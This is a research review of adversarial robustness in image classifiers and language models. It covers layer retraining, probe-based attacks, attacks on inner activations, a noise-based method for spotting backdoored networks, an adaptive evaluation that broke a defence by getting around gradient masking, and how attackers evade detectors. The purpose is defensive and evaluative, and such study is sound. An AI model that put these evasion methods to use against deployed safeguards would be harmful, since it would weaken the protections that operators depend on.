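In undefended networks, t-SNE and CKA profiles show little drift in the early layers and large drift in the late ones, but retraining has the most effect in the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel found both patterns. They used t-SNE to map activations from individual image positions in a ResNet-50, and saw that clean and attacked images already differed after the first of four modules and hardly overlapped after the last. In their account, the later modules amplify differences that begin early.

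Amplification can explain why a small change in an early layer becomes a large one in a late layer, but not why retraining the late layers fails. If each layer only multiplied the drift, as in networks A and B, halving a late layer's factor would help as much as halving an early layer's. Something must prevent the late layers from reducing the drift while still separating the classes.

One possible reason is that the early layers discard the features that an attacker can't easily change. Consider a two-layer network that classifies images of cats and dogs. Layer 1 outputs a background value, which is −10 or 10 equally often for both animals, and a texture value, which is −1 for cats and 1 for dogs. Layer 2 passes on only the texture value, and the network classifies the image as a dog if that value is positive. An attacker can shift the texture value by 2 but can't change the background.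 Layer 1 ignores the shape value in the images, which is also −1 for cats and 1 for dogs but which the attacker can shift by only 0.1.

| Network | Relative error after layer 1 | Relative error after layer 2 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0% |
| Layer 2 retrained | 0.20 | Depends on the new layer | At most 50% |
| Layer 1 retrained to output shape instead of texture | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100% |

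In the original network, the drift is ten times as large after layer 2 as before it, because that layer removes the background, which made the drift look small by comparison. But retraining layer 2 can't make the network do better than guessing, because the attacker can give a cat and a dog on the same background a texture value of 0, and layer 2 then can't distinguish them. Retraining layer 1 solves the problem without any change to layer 2.

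This is the same argument as the collision bounds. Retraining every layer after a cut-off applies it in practice, but shows only what one set of later layers achieved, so a failed run doesn't prove that the frozen layers have lost the necessary information.

Real convolutional layers are usually wide, so they probably don't discard features as completely as layer 1 in the example does. They may keep a robust feature, but so weakly or so mixed with others that only a long series of retrained layers can recover it. This would explain why late modules failed in Siddiqui and Breuel's experiments while blocks 2 and 3 succeeded in those of Gowda and colleagues. The earlier vision transformer result, where neutralising the attack in the first layer was enough, also fits this explanation.

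### What retraining can't separate

Layers trained together adapt to each other. When Siddiqui and Breuel retrained the early modules, these had to produce robust features in a form that the frozen late modules could use. When they retrained the late modules, those had to work with features from early layers that had been trained without adversarial examples. Each result therefore depends on how well one part can adapt to the other, as well as on where the vulnerability lies. Making the network robust by retraining a layer also doesn't show that this layer was the vulnerable one, because a filter that removed the perturbation before the first layer would make the network robust too, whichever layer had been amplifying it.

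Comparisons between modules also mix position with size, since block 4 of ResNet-18 has 57 times as many weights as block 1. *Elytra* (2025) reports that a vision transformer did better on attacked images as fewer of its parameters were frozen during adversarial training. Size could help explain why block 1 failed in CURE's experiments and, as Siddiqui and Breuel suggest, why the middle modules mattered more on ImageNet. It can't explain why retraining the late modules failed on CIFAR-10, because those modules had most of the weights. Retraining the same number of randomly chosen weights in each module would control for size.

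The strength of the attack can also affect the comparison. Siddiqui and Breuel acknowledge that stronger attacks than PGD exist, but argue that the absolute numbers don't matter because they are comparing layers. This works only if a stronger attack would lower all the scores by similar amounts. A network that joins conventional layers to adversarially trained ones could mask its gradients more than either original network, which would make it look more robust than it is. Their contrast between early and late retraining on CIFAR-10 is probably large enough to remain under a stronger attack, but a narrow advantage over full adversarial training might disappear, as the MeanSparse results showed.

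Another weakness of the ImageNet experiment is its single-step adversarial training, which can cause catastrophic overfitting. This overfitting distorts the early layers most, so even a partial form of it could have made the early modules look less useful than they would be after training with a stronger attack.

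## Testing image classifiers through their inner layers

Retraining or resetting a layer changes the network under study. An experimenter can instead keep the weights fixed and use the inner activations in the test, usually by training a probe, a small classifier that takes one layer's activations as input. For example, a probe on the tenth layer of a CIFAR-10 network outputs ten logits, one per class. These logits give a prediction based on that layer, which the experimenter can score or attack just like the network's final prediction.

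### Using probes to find failures at the output

In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) used probes to attack 24 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100. They trained a probe on each residual block, then looked for perturbations that raised a weighted mixture of one probe's loss and the network's own loss. They scored attacks only on the network's final answer, so every success is a failure of the network itself.

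A probe can help an attacker when the gradient of the network's output is zero. Suppose the last layers of a network output "cat" whenever an inner value z is above 0 and "dog" otherwise, with the same confidence however large z is. For an image with z = 3, a small change to the pixels doesn't affect the output, so its gradient is zero. But the small change does affect a probe that measures z, so the attacker can use the probe's gradient to adjust the pixels until z reaches −1 and the network outputs "dog".

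The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of about 8/255. LAFEAT is the name of the attack.

| Defence | Robust accuracy reported earlier | Under AutoAttack | Under LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 40.22% | 39.77% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.70% | 36.45% | 35.14% |
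| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.04% | 60.04% | 59.94% |

Seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks scored more than 20 points below their reported figures. However, AutoAttack, which uses only the output, alone accounted for about 97% of the total drop. Adding probes lowered the scores by a further 0.1 to 2.3 points, and by no more than 0.25 points for 13 of the 20 networks.

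Extra computing time alone doesn't explain those small gains. The strongest version of the attack can run an image through the network up to 100,000 times, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack, but a version limited to 6,000 runs also beat AutoAttack on all 24 networks. Besides the probes, the attack includes three changes, among them a new loss function. In a test on 14 defences, those three changes alone beat AutoAttack on nine, and adding the probes raised this to all 14.

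Yu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop treating a network as a single function from image to label. Their results support using probes as an extra check, especially for an unusual defence that might mask its gradients. The probes make little difference for an ordinary adversarially trained network. A WideResNet trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 41.05% when attacked with the probes and 41.21% when attacked without them.

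The attack also gives little information about which layer caused a failure. The most useful probe was usually on the second-to-last residual block, though for one defence it was on the sixth from last. In the example above, the attacker used the probe on z to decide where to search, but the weakness could be in any earlier layer that lets a few pixels move z from 3 to −1.

### Attacking the activations directly

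In *LAFEAT*, the attacker can change only the image. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) attacked the inner layers directly in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They cut an adversarially trained network after a given layer and ran PGD on the remaining layers, with that layer's activations as the input. On all five datasets, the remaining layers were less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under an attack on the image. Accuracy generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then rose again over the last few layers.

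The meaning of these results depends on how far the attacker may change the activations. For each layer, the researchers attacked the test images in the ordinary way, recorded the largest change in any single activation, and averaged it over the images. They set the limit on each activation's change in proportion to that average, and let every activation in the layer change by the full limit at once.

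The test can allow a larger total change to a layer than an attack on the image causes, because it lets every activation move as far as the one the attack changed most. Suppose an attack changes a layer's four activations by 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The test then lets all four move by 0.5, so the total change can have a Euclidean length of 1.0, compared with 0.53 for the attack. The gap can be far larger in a layer with tens of thousands of activations. Part of the apparent weakness of the inner layers may therefore come from changes that no permitted image could cause.

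Kumari and colleagues provide a way to check this, because they also turned the attack on inner layers into an attack on images. They first found a damaging change to a layer's activations, then searched for a change to the image, within the usual size limit, that would produce it.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy under the attack through an inner layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.41% | 47.46% |
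| CIFAR-100 | 23.01% | 22.87% |
| MNIST | 92.52% | 90.78% |

These results are for the best layer on each dataset, which was always close to the input. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the inner attack came within 0.2 points of ordinary PGD with ten steps. Either the search failed to find suitable images, or an attacker cannot produce most of the damaging activations by changing the image. The inner layers' low accuracy is real, but someone who controls only the image may not be able to cause it.

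Kumari and colleagues also estimated how much the layers remaining after each point in the network amplify small changes. The whole network amplified them less after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but the groups of later layers showed no such pattern. Adversarial training may make the early layers suppress perturbations, so that the later layers seldom receive large ones. However, the estimate uses random noise, so it can miss the directions an attacker would choose.

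### Random noise in the activations

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) also leaves the image and the weights fixed and changes the activations, but with random noise. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ after every activation function, runs the same image through the network many times, and counts how often each class scores highest. Like the Perturbation Evaluation Framework, APEX disturbs inner layers, but it is meant to reveal what a network learned in training.

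With little noise, the result depends on the image. Ren and colleagues define an image's escape noise as the smallest σ at which the network assigns the original class in no more than half of the runs. At σ = 0.2, a typical CIFAR-10 horse kept its label, while an unusual one was already sometimes classified as a bird or an aeroplane. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, escape noise was strongly correlated with existing measures of how typical an image is. Escape noise also fell steadily as the researchers gave more of the training images random labels, but adding noise to the input or the weights instead showed no consistent trend.

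With enough noise, a ReLU network's prediction no longer depends on the image. Ren and colleagues prove that the logits are then the sum of two parts. The first depends on the noise and the weights and grows in proportion to the noise level σ, while the second depends on the image and stays within a fixed limit. Suppose that, for one draw of the noise, the first part puts "frog" ahead of every other class by 0.5σ, and the image can shift any logit by at most 5. The image can then close a gap of at most 10, so the network predicts "frog" for every image once σ is above 20. Repeating this with many draws gives a distribution of predictions that depends only on the network.

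This distribution can expose a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone plants altered images in the training data so that the network outputs a chosen target class whenever a trigger pattern appears. The researchers tested five such attacks on three architectures. Under heavy noise, clean networks spread their predictions over many classes, while backdoored ones almost always predicted the target class. The effect was weaker in vision transformers. It also depends on adding noise at every layer, since noise in a single shallow layer produced sharply concentrated predictions and noise in a single deep layer produced much more varied ones.

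The case studies concern unusual images, random labels and backdoors, so they don't show that a high escape noise protects an image from an attack. Random noise rarely changes activations in the direction an attacker would choose, and much of it produces activations that no image could cause. Ren and colleagues see the latter as an advantage, because it lets them explore parts of the network that input noise cannot reach. But it is a drawback when judging the danger from altered images, as it was for the direct attacks on inner layers.

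Comparing escape noise between networks also needs care because, as with spectral norms, rescaling neighbouring layers can change it without changing any prediction. The researchers found that escape noise stayed almost constant over training while the network's confidence rose. This rules out a simple effect of larger logits, but not an effect of rescaling.

### A defence built on intermediate predictions

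A probe can also show whether an attack on the output changes the predictions of earlier layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a linear probe at each layer of a ResNet-152 that they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, then attacked the network's output on 128 images. The attack barely reduced the accuracy of most probes. Only the probes at the last few layers began to favour the wrong class, so probes at the middle layers could still identify a dog in an image that the network classified as a car.

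They then attacked individual probes. Each attack reduced the target probe's accuracy to zero and also lowered accuracy at nearby layers, but distant layers were mostly unaffected. Attacks on early, middle and late layers seemed to form roughly three groups.

This is hard to reconcile with *LAFEAT*, where fooling an inner probe usually fooled the output as well. Yu and colleagues saw this in several defended networks and in an undefended WideResNet attacked at its 17th convolution. The type of probe may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues' probes averaged each feature over the whole image, while those of Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave each feature a separate weight at every position. An early layer of a ResNet-152 can have hundreds of thousands of activations, so an attacker may be able to fool a probe that weights them separately by making many small changes that have little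 effect on the rest of the network.

A middle layer's probe can be right even when the network's output is wrong. In a chain of layers, a perturbation can reach the output only through the layers in between, so the middle layer's activations must already contain whatever causes the error, but the probe gives it little weight.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the surviving predictions as a defence. Their network receives each image at four resolutions, with added noise and small random shifts, and combines the probes' logits using a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers. It then scores each class by a value such as its median or third highest across the layers, so that no single layer can determine the result.

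For example, suppose an attack has made layer C very confident that a cat is a dog:

| Layer | Cat and dog logits | After subtracting the layer's highest logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 0, −1 |
| B | 3, 1 | 0, −2 |
| C | 0, 20 | −20, 0 |
| Combined | Mean: 1.7, 7.3 | Median: 0, −1 |

The mean gives "dog", but CrossMax gives "cat". (Its second subtraction changes nothing here, because the highest remaining value for each class is already 0.)

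Under the version of AutoAttack for networks with randomness, a combination of three such networks reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, above the best published scores. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so their standard error is nearly four percentage points.

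Much of the apparent benefit came from the inner layers. With multi-resolution input alone, a single network scored 25.0% on CIFAR-100, and combining its layers' predictions raised this to 46.3%. On CIFAR-10, the same step raised the score from 41.4% to 53.1%.

However, the experiments with individual probes had already shown that the inner predictions were not robust, since attacking a probe directly reduced its accuracy to zero. The inner predictions had withstood the attack on the output because changing them did not help that attack succeed. A layer's resistance to an attack on another part of the network is therefore not evidence that the layer is robust.

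Combining fragile layers can still help if no single perturbation can fool enough of them. Suppose an attacker has an ℓ₂ budget of 1. Moving the image by 0.6 in one direction fools the output, and moving it by 0.6 in a perpendicular direction fools an inner probe. Attacking the output alone doesn't change the probe's answer, but combining the two moves fools both, and their combined length of 0.85 is within the budget. If each move had to be 0.8 long, the combined length would be 1.13, so the attacker could fool either the output or the probe but not both. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only by attacking the output and the probe together.

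### The adaptive evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, made such an attack. They first checked whether the original evaluation had been strong enough. They altered the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial input nearby, then ran the original attack on the altered network. The attack found an adversarial input only 60% of the time, even though one always existed.

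One cause was the randomness, which made the loss vary from run to run, and another was CrossMax. In the example above, the attacker needs one more layer, say B, to favour "dog". Raising B's dog logit from 1 to 1.9 brings this closer, but the medians stay at 0 and −1, so the gradient does not reflect the progress. With a simple mean, the same change raises the score for "dog" by 0.3. The researchers therefore searched for perturbations on a copy of the network that used the mean, then tested them on the real defence with CrossMax. They also averaged gradients over many random runs.

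| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, searching with the mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with another that the team had developed separately lowered the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. Each result comes from ten runs on 100 test images. The defence still does better than an undefended network, which would score close to zero, but most of its apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

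The first version of this evaluation wrongly put the defence's robust accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified the bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its limit of 8/255 from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255, more than half of the brightness range. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the figures above come from their corrected version. They now recommend saving the final attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

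Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly bounded adaptive attack. He tested a stronger network that combines all 54 available layers, while Zhang and colleagues trained theirs with the publicly released code, so his result doesn't contradict the 14%. His figure is also an upper bound that a better attack could lower, and it is less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

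Fort also objects that some successful attacks may not be errors. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and most people chose the same classes as the network, road for a house and mountain for a sea. If a perturbation really changes what an image shows, counting the new answer as a failure makes the network look worse than it is. But two images are too few to show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations looked like the wrong class. The original paper had also treated human-readable perturbations as a sign of robustness, but this defence produces them and still fails on most images.

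### Detecting attacks from activations

Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that disagreement between layers could also be used to detect images that someone has tampered with. Detection is easier than defence because the system only has to reject the image, not classify it correctly. Researchers have built detectors that use many properties of inner activations, such as how common a layer's activations are among clean images, or how far they lie from the typical activations of each class.

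*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistency between layers. Its first test reconstructs intermediate layers' activations from those of the last layer before the logits. A large error suggests that the late activations no longer match the earlier ones, and the test also accounts for how concentrated the error is in particular layers. The second test makes altered copies of the image and compares how much the logits change with how much the intermediate activations change. The detector combines the two scores and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. Mumcu and Yilmaz's detector works in the opposite direction, from early layers to late ones, but neither method needs a clean copy of the image.

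Both methods should catch an attack that disturbs the late layers and leaves the early ones nearly intact, the pattern that probes on the ResNet-152 showed. But that attacker was only trying to change the output. An attacker who knows about the detector also wants to keep the detector's score below the threshold, and can look for a perturbation that makes the intermediate activations fit the wrong answer. Sabour and colleagues showed in 2016 that attackers can choose perturbations for their effect on inner representations.

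Detectors have generally done badly under attacks designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in 2017, and *GraphRectify* (2026), which proposes a way to transfer detectors from one network to another, notes that adaptive attacks can often defeat detectors that looked reliable in earlier tests. Its final evaluation therefore uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Such an attack succeeds only if the network misclassifies the image and the detector lets it through. The success rate should be reported with the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags, because a detector that rejects every image would stop every attack.

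## Language models: three measures of the responsible layer disagree

Small changes to the input, such as a few typos in a maths question, can also make language models fail. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers responsible for such failures, using all three meanings of "responsible". They measured drift, used activation patching, and trained small adapters to repair the damage. The three measures pointed to different layers.

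The main experiments used five models with 3.8 to 9 billion weights: Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The main task was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning before giving an answer. The researchers damaged the questions with typos, errors typical of scanned text (OCR noise), wrong spacing, wrong capitals, speech-like misspellings and homophones. Most of these changed 5% or 10% of the characters, and the homophones usually replaced 20% of the words. Such ordinary noise is closer to fog in an image than to an adversarial attack such as PGD.

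A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes activations for every token at every layer. Each layer adds to a token's activations partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The model then predicts one new token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

### How the three measures work

The first measure, divergence, is a form of drift. For each layer, Labiosa and colleagues average the activations over all tokens, once for the clean question (c) and once for the damaged one (p), and compute

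divergence = 1 − cos(c, p).

It is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Averaging makes it possible to compare texts with different numbers of tokens, which is useful because a typo often splits a word into more tokens. But it can hide changes. If the damage raises an activation by 1 at one token and lowers it by 1 at another, the average stays the same.

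The second measure comes from activation patching, applied to one layer at a time, on questions that a model answered correctly when clean and incorrectly when damaged. A layer's rescue rate is the share of these questions that the model answered correctly once that layer was patched.

As a check, they also replaced the activations at all layers at once, and counted a model's patching results as confirmed only if this rescued at least 80% of the answers. Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3-8B (90%) passed, while Qwen2.5-7B (67%), Mistral (at most 65%) and Gemma (60%) failed. A complete replacement should reproduce the clean run exactly, so a rate of 60% suggests a fault in the procedure, perhaps in how it matched the tokens of the two texts.

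The third measure is the gain in accuracy from an adapter. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a trainable product BA, multiplied by a constant. This experiment used rank 4, so B has four columns and A has four rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that means training about 33,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. The researchers attached adapters to about five neighbouring layers at a time and trained them on damaged questions with correct solutions. They then compared the adapted model's accuracy on damaged test questions with the unmodified model's.

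### Two patterns of divergence

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma, divergence starts high and then partly fades. By the last layer, 34–60% of the initial divergence has disappeared in Phi-3.5 and 21–51% in Gemma, depending on the type of damage. Labiosa and colleagues call this pattern "spike-and-suppress".

In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen, only 0–5% has gone by the last layer, except with homophones (35–40%). Divergence in these models builds up with depth, a pattern the researchers call "late-accumulation". In Llama-3-8B, it is on average 5.3 times as large in the deepest third of the layers as in the shallowest third. This ratio increases with model size. It is 1.6, 2.9 and 4.1 in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, and it rises from 2.1 in a Llama model with 1 billion weights to 5.3 in Llama-3-8B. The evidence for this trend comes from only two model families, and from only two sizes of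 Llama.

In the two models that the researchers checked, Phi-3.5 and Mistral, the profile had nearly the same shape for GSM8K as for two other sets of questions.

A model can have high divergence without being fragile. Under three new kinds of typo, Llama-3-8B had a final-layer divergence of 0.066 to 0.105, compared with 0.016 to 0.023 for Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 kept 87–90% of its correct answers, while Phi-3.5 kept 60–72%.

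Within a single model, divergence in the late layers is a better indicator of failure than divergence in earlier layers. In Phi-3.5, questions that the model got wrong because of the damage had about the same divergence as the others up to layer 14. By layers 28 to 32, their average divergence was 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations higher for most types of damage. Part of this difference may reflect the wrong answer itself, as with the low CKA near the output of image classifiers.

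### Patching depends on which tokens the experimenter restores

Patching pointed to early layers in Phi-3.5, where the rescue rate was highest at layers 1 to 8, and in Llama-3-8B, where it peaked at layer 1 and stayed above the baseline up to layer 8. These results come from 50 and 100 pairs of questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, passed the 80% check, but its rescue rate was highest (82.1%) at layer 23 of 48 and lowest (26.2%) at the last layer. Random noise rescued 20.5% of the answers in that model, which makes its other figures harder to interpret.

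Early patches may work better for a simpler reason. Each new token reads information about the question through attention at every layer. If an experimenter restores the question's activations only at layer 20, new tokens can still read the damaged versions at earlier layers. A patch at layer 1 leaves almost nothing damaged. Rescue rates would then fall with depth regardless of where the problem started.

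Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found the opposite pattern with a different kind of patch. They tested the 64-layer Qwen3-32B on reworded multiple-choice questions and restored only the activations of the last token before the answer. Doing this at layer 54 rescued 80.7% of 187 failures. To compare layers fairly, they also moved the activations towards the clean ones by the same distance at each layer. The correct answer's lead over its nearest rival grew by 0.02 at layer 40, 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56.

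A patch on the last token probably works better in late layers because most of the relevant information from the rest of the question has reached that token by then. After an earlier patch, the token still receives information from damaged tokens. Hu and colleagues did not test layers before 40 in this comparison, so they cannot rule out an effect there. Their results are compatible with those of Labiosa and colleagues, because restoring a whole question works better in early layers, while restoring only its last token works better in late ones. A claim that patching has found the causal layer should therefore state which tokens were restored.

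Experimenters can also restore only the damaged tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this but excludes examples in which the damage changes the number of tokens, because the positions would no longer match. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) restores one category of token at a time in Hindi and Malayalam questions. Patching one layer at a time may also fail to identify a responsible layer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), no single layer or band of layers stood out as the place where restoring activations brought back the correct token. The paper notes that determining whether the cause was spread out or merely undetected would require further tests, such as patching several consecutive layers together.

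Hu and colleagues also show that a correction's direction matters as well as its size. Moving the last token's activations halfway to their clean values rescued 51.4% of 72 failures, while random changes of the same length rescued 2.8%. In another test, restoring the output of a single attention component in layer 53 or 54 reduced the drift at layer 54 by about 10% on average but had no clear average effect on the answers. However, only three of the 244 rewordings in that test had caused an error before the restoration.

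### The negative correlation between divergence and patching

To compare the measures, Labiosa and colleagues calculated rank correlations across each model's layers:

| Model | Divergence and patching | Divergence and adapter gain | Patching and adapter gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (passed the check) | −0.88 | −0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B (passed) | −0.72 | 0.63 | −0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.75 | 0.69 | −0.73 |
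| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.74 |

In the two models that passed the patching check, layers with more divergence had lower rescue rates. This is the main evidence that restoration does not help most at the layers that change most.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the researchers estimate that a model's layers provide only as much information as three to five independent observations. With five independent observations, two unrelated rankings would match exactly or be exact opposites about once in 60 times, and with four, once in 12. The reported p-values below 0.001 are therefore hard to accept. Also, if one curve rises steadily with depth and another falls steadily, their correlation is near −1 whatever causes the changes. In Llama-3, divergence rises and rescue rates fall, so the correlation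 adds little to those two facts.

The result for Phi-3.5 is more surprising, because its divergence is high at the start and patching also works best near the start. The two could still be negatively correlated if the high divergence is confined to the very first layer. For example:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
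| Rescue rate | 50% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The divergence ends at half its initial value and the overall trend is downward, but the rank correlation is −1. The "spike-and-suppress" label can therefore apply even when divergence rises through most of the network.

The correlations with adapter gain are even less certain. None was statistically significant in Phi-3.5 or Llama-3, and in Phi-3.5, adapters tended to do better at the layers where patching did better.

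### Where adapters did harm

The table shows how the adapters changed accuracy on damaged GSM8K questions, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over three training runs and six types of damage.

| Layers with adapters | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| Worst group | −5.3 (10–14) | −7.8 (8–11) | −6.4 (5–9) |
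| Deepest group | +0.2 (27–31) | +0.3 (24–27) | +1.1 (27–31) |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

No adapter improved accuracy by more than 1.1 points, and most reduced it. The first sweep did not test layers 10–14 of Llama-3-8B, but when the researchers trained new adapters, accuracy for that group fell by 12.2 points. The worst group was therefore before or around the middle of the network in all three models.

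Labiosa and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that the diagnostics point to the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, patching pointed to layers 1–8, but adapters there reduced performance by at most 1.4 points, far less than at layers 10–14. In Llama-3-8B, adapters did badly at layers 5–9, which overlap with the range that patching indicated, but they did worse at layers 10–14. Qwen2.5-7B had failed the patching check, so the researchers used two other indicators, based on its weights and gradients, to predict the best place for an adapter, and recorded the prediction in advance. That group of layers turned out to be the worst, which is a clear failure of those two indicators but not of patching or divergence.

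In Llama-3 and Qwen, divergence was a reasonable indicator, since it was largest in the deepest layers, where adapters did the least harm. This contradicts the researchers' advice to avoid layers with high divergence but fits their advice to use the deepest layers by default. Even in the deepest layers, the expected gain is close to zero.

Every Mistral adapter reduced accuracy, by up to 19.4 points, but retraining one group at a fifth of the learning rate produced a gain of 0.13 points instead. Because the result depended so much on the learning rate, the researchers excluded Mistral from their conclusions. A lower rate might reduce the losses in the other models too. Gemma's accuracy changed by less than a point wherever they placed the adapter.

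### Why an early adapter might do more damage

Labiosa and colleagues suggest that an early adapter does harm because its changes affect every later layer, which they call cascade disruption. Patching supplies the exact clean activations for a particular question, which the experimenter can obtain only by also having the undamaged text. An adapter has to learn a general correction, which it also applies to clean questions.

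Suppose typos raise an activation by 1 in one question and lower it by 1 in another. Patching reverses both changes. An adapter can do so only if the damaged text shows which change occurred. If it always subtracts 1, it corrects the activation for the first question and makes the error worse for the second.

To test the idea, the researchers gave clean questions to each model with and without an adapter and measured how far the two versions diverged at each layer. The divergence was zero before the adapter and continued through every layer after it. Total divergence was largest for the earliest adapters, and in all four models, adapters that caused more of it tended to reduce accuracy more (the correlations were between −0.43 and −0.66, across six groups of layers in each model).

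However, an early adapter has more layers after it, which automatically increases its total. In a 32-layer model, an adapter that caused a divergence of 0.01 at its first layer and every later one would have a total of 0.32 if it started at layer 0, but only 0.05 if it started at layer 27. The mechanism may explain why the deepest adapters are almost harmless, but it also predicts the most harm at layers 0–4, and adapters there did much less harm than those nearer the middle.

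The training itself may have made the models worse at maths. Adapters at all layers reduced accuracy on clean questions by 8.1 to 14.1 points, about as much as on damaged ones. Cascade disruption could explain this, but so could training solutions that taught the models a worse way of reasoning.

The researchers repeated the sweep for Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with short answers. Only one group of layers had a clear effect, a loss of 1.8 points at layers 10–14 of Phi-3.5. The researchers suggest that small disturbances accumulate when a model writes a long solution, which would explain why scores fell more on GSM8K. Neither model gained more than half a point from any adapter.

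### An apparent gain from cutting answers short

Labiosa and colleagues tried to repair Phi-3.5 by training adapters at layers 15–19 with an extra penalty for changing the model's activations. With a limit of 512 tokens, the adapters reduced accuracy on damaged questions by 3.5 points. An earlier test had shown a gain of 7.3 points, but it stopped each model after 100 tokens, often before it reached the final answer, and counted any unfinished solution as wrong.

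The short limit favours a model that writes less, even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose the original model can solve 80 of 100 problems, but only 40 of them within 100 tokens. A modified model that can solve 75, with 50 of them inside the limit, appears to gain 10 points, although it solves five fewer problems without the limit. The researchers now recommend checking every such repair with a comparison that accounts for answer length.

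An adapter at layers 24–27 of Qwen2.5-7B, trained without the penalty, had a similar reversal, from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5. Newly trained adapters at those layers gained 0.3 points. Changing how the adapters were trained therefore made a difference of almost eight points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst groups of layers in that model. Each figure in the sweep comes from three training runs with the same settings, so the variation between those runs doesn't reflect this larger uncertainty.

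### Random damage and chosen words

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared several measures in smaller models, four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. They damaged 300 passages of text and measured how much the model's own continuation changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measured the average loss per token, which is higher when a model finds text less predictable. The results for the smallest GPT-2 with a damage rate of 30% were:

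| Damage | Change in continuation | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 3.92 |
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters changed the continuation most, but random tokens raised the loss most. The ranking of perturbations therefore depends on the measure even at the model's output, before any layers are compared.

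Chan and colleagues also computed CKA at each layer and found the lowest similarity for random characters and typos. Some of the low similarity comes from misaligned tokens. If a typo splits one token into two, every later token shifts one place, and CKA compares it with its neighbour in the original text. The comparison is reliable only for random tokens and shuffling, which preserve the number of tokens. Averaging over tokens, as Labiosa and colleagues do, avoids this problem but discards word order.

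For the same reason, Chan and colleagues used only those two kinds of damage for activation patching. They restored one attention head at a time; the smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 heads that work in parallel. Restoring a head reduced the loss more when its weights tended to copy the tokens it read, with correlations of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. This link remained after they accounted for each head's layer and the size of its weights. They warn that copying may not be the reason, because these heads may have more influence in general.

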